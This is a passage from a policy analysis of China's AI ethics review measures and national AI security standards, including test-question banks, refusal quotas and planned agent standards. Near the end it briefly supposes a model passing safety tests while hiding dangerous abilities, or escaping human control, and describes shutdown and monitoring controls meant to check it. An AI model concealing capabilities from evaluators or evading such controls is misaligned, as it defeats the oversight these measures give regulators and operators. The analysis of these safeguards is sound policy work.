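A defender of China's record could reply that the country handles AI ethics through review rules and doesn't need standards for it. The Ministry of Science and Technology published general rules in October 2023, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). MIIT and nine other agencies adopted a version for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and MIIT announced it on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

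An unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes the review process. Universities, companies and other organisations that do AI research or development set up an ethics committee, or can pay an outside service centre to do the review. The project head submits the project's plan, data sources, algorithms and a risk assessment. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. Projects on an official list of riskier work also go to outside experts.

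Committees consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. These criteria overlap heavily with the ethics and governance subjects in the 2024 guidelines, so a company can face ethics requirements even without a standard. Ethics also has a political side here. CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes the committees' task as confirming that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order.

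The reply is only partly convincing. The general rules came out almost two years after the 2021 deadline for pre-research on ethics, so they can't explain why so little had happened by then. Article 4 of the AI measures also calls for separate ethics standards at the international, national, industry and group levels.

A review committee has to judge whether the criteria for selecting training data are "reasonable" and whether developers have taken steps against bias, but the measures set no threshold for either. Two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same project. A standard test for bias would make their decisions easier to compare.

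MIIT has begun trying out the system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that a pilot announced in May would start in provinces with national pilot zones for AI. In August, Xinhua reported that MIIT was organising ethics review work in several cities. The pilots could create demand for ethics standards, but any standards project they prompt will probably finish too late for the 2026 target.

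### The security standards

In May 2023, China's first national standard on AI security was still awaiting approval. It covered how to assess the security of machine learning algorithms. Two years later, SAC had issued a mandatory standard and three recommended ones for generative AI.

The mandatory standard is SAMR and SAC's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). The three recommended standards came out together in April 2025. One sets basic requirements for generative AI services and is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The other two are SAMR and SAC's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) and *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). A fifth standard covers the platforms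 AI runs on, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing Platforms (GB/T 45958-2025)*.

| Number | Subject | Legal status | Issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025 | Labels for AI-generated content | Mandatory | 28 February 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Generative AI services | Recommended | 25 April 2025 | 1 November 2025 |
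| GB/T 45652-2025 | Training data for generative AI | Recommended | 25 April 2025 | 1 November 2025 |
| GB/T 45674-2025 | Data annotation for generative AI | Recommended | 25 April 2025 | 1 November 2025 |
| GB/T 45958-2025 | AI computing platforms | Recommended | 2025 | 1 February 2026 |

The AI subcommittee's risk management standard would be a sixth if risk management counts as security.

### How a standard gains force from regulation

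The labelling standard is mandatory, and a regulation also backs it. CAC and three other agencies issued the labelling measures on 7 March 2025, a week after SAC issued the standard, and both took effect on 1 September. The measures require labels that users can notice and hidden labels in the file's data, and the standard sets out how to make them. Providers must also submit material about their labels when they file an algorithm with the authorities. Li (2025), of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, writes that China issued the standard and seven practice guides to help implement the measures.

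A recommended standard has to gain its force indirectly. For generative AI services, this happened in five steps:

1. In 2023, CAC issued interim measures on generative AI services. Providers whose services could shape public opinion have to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms.
2. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document with detailed requirements for training data and generated content. CSET's translation describes them as "very specific oversight processes". The document was not a national standard, so TC260 could publish it without going through SAC's full approval procedure.
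3. In May 2024, TC260 released a draft national standard based on that document.
4. In April 2025, SAC issued the final version as GB/T 45654.
5. Before launch, a provider can test its service by the methods in the standard and use the results in its filing. The introduction to the standard lists support for filing and registration among its purposes.

In CSET's translation, a provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and update it at least once a month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The questions it should not refuse cover subjects such as China's political system, history and customs, so a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive question.

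Providers are not legally required to follow a recommended standard, but one that ignores this standard has to show in some other way that its service is secure, and officials can use the same tests to check the service. This probably gives the standard considerable practical force, though the evidence is indirect. The drafters call it a reference for authorities. CSET doubts that officials can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

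Regulation may also have sped up the drafting. TC260 took about 14 months to turn its technical document into an issued standard, 11 of them after the public draft. The standards on training data and annotation took longer. SAC issued them 23 months after May 2023, when Yao and colleagues were already calling for both to support CAC's rules. TC260 began the computing platform standard in 2022, before CAC had drafted its generative AI rules, and SAC issued it at least two years later.

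No ethics standard has been issued, so there is no drafting time to compare. The closest measure is the five years since the deadline for ethics pre-research at the end of 2021. Because there is no known national project, this mostly shows how long ethics has gone without a standard rather than how long drafting has taken.

### Whether there was a shift

If standards are counted by title, China had issued no AI security standards by the end of 2023 and issued at least five in the second period. The machine learning standard awaiting approval in May 2023 is not counted because its title does not contain "artificial intelligence". China apparently issued no ethics standards in either period, so the security standards did not replace any.

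A wider definition makes the change look less abrupt. The 2023 white paper lists 11 national standards and one industry standard, issued from 2021 to 2023, as directly relevant to AI security. All but one concern biometrics, such as face, voice and gait recognition. The exception covers data from cars, and Yao and colleagues credit it with supporting rules on car data. TC260 was therefore already using standards to back regulation of particular kinds of data before 2025, and it then extended the approach to generative AI.

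TC260's work in 2026 is stronger evidence of a lasting change. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that the committee set up an AI security working group in the spring, led by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Siemens and Dell. At its first meeting it discussed eight proposals for new standards and five standards in development.

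Two of the planned standards are mandatory, and CAC is closely involved in both:

- **Human-like AI services.** CAC published draft rules for these services in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026. TC260 was drafting a standard at the same time and now has to revise it to match. The working group's leaders expect approval in April 2027.
- **AI agents.** CAC proposed this standard, and China Mobile is leading the drafting. SAC's notice no. 41 of 2026, dated 27 June, gives the project 18 months, so it should run until December 2027.

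Neither standard is likely to count toward the 2026 target. Anyone counting by English titles could mistakenly include the agent standard, because SAC's planned English title for it does contain "artificial intelligence". According to SESEC, some of those involved object that the definition of an agent is still unclear and that binding rules could hold back a young technology.

The standard for human-like services also shows how a security standard can cover ethical issues. Its drafters are debating over-reliance on AI and the protection of children. Xinhua's report on the ethics pilot lists emotional dependence as an ethical risk, so TC260 may end up regulating some of the risks on the ethics agenda without issuing an ethics standard.

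### What the security standards protect against

The standard for generative AI services is mostly about content. Its 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
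| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful medical information |

Providers need at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. About three quarters of the questions that the standard assigns to particular risks therefore concern core values or discrimination. Providers also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords that covers the same two groups and is updated weekly.

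The discrimination tests are the part of the standard closest to the fairness work in the 2024 guidelines. But they check whether a model produces discriminatory content, not whether an AI system treats people fairly when it sorts job or loan applications.

The standard's official English title uses "security", but CSET's translation uses "safety" because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems. Neither word conveys how much of the standard is about political content. CSET says in its introduction to an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, that the main aim is to stop AI systems from generating content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft training data standard, describes a similar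 mixture of physical safety, measures against disinformation, and censorship.

Providers must also get consent to train on personal information, and let users opt out of having their input used for training in no more than four clicks. They must keep the systems that train a model separate from those that run it, and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour.

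The list of 31 risks largely omits dangerous capabilities. It does not explicitly mention help with building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. Some harmful answers would still fail under other headings, such as the promotion of terrorism or danger to people's health. But the list concerns a model's answers to test questions, so a model could pass despite having dangerous abilities that the questions don't reveal. The international guideline on generative AI risks that China has proposed with other countries also seems to focus on other problems. Xinhua cites deepfakes and model "poisoning" as the risks that prompted it.

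Among the TC260 projects that SESEC describes, the agent standard comes closest to dealing with loss of control. It would cover human intervention in high-risk operations, continuous monitoring, and emergency shutdown. A separate proposal on how agents process data would add checks whenever an agent calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. These controls could help an operator notice and stop an agent that is acting harmfully, but they don't measure how dangerous the underlying model is.

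For now, the ethics review measures address human control more directly than the standard for generative AI services does. According to Geopolitechs' translation, committees must ask whether users can control and intervene in a system's basic operation, and whether its developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies. Highly autonomous decision systems meant for settings with safety or health risks also need a second review by outside experts. The measures do not specify how a committee should test any of this.
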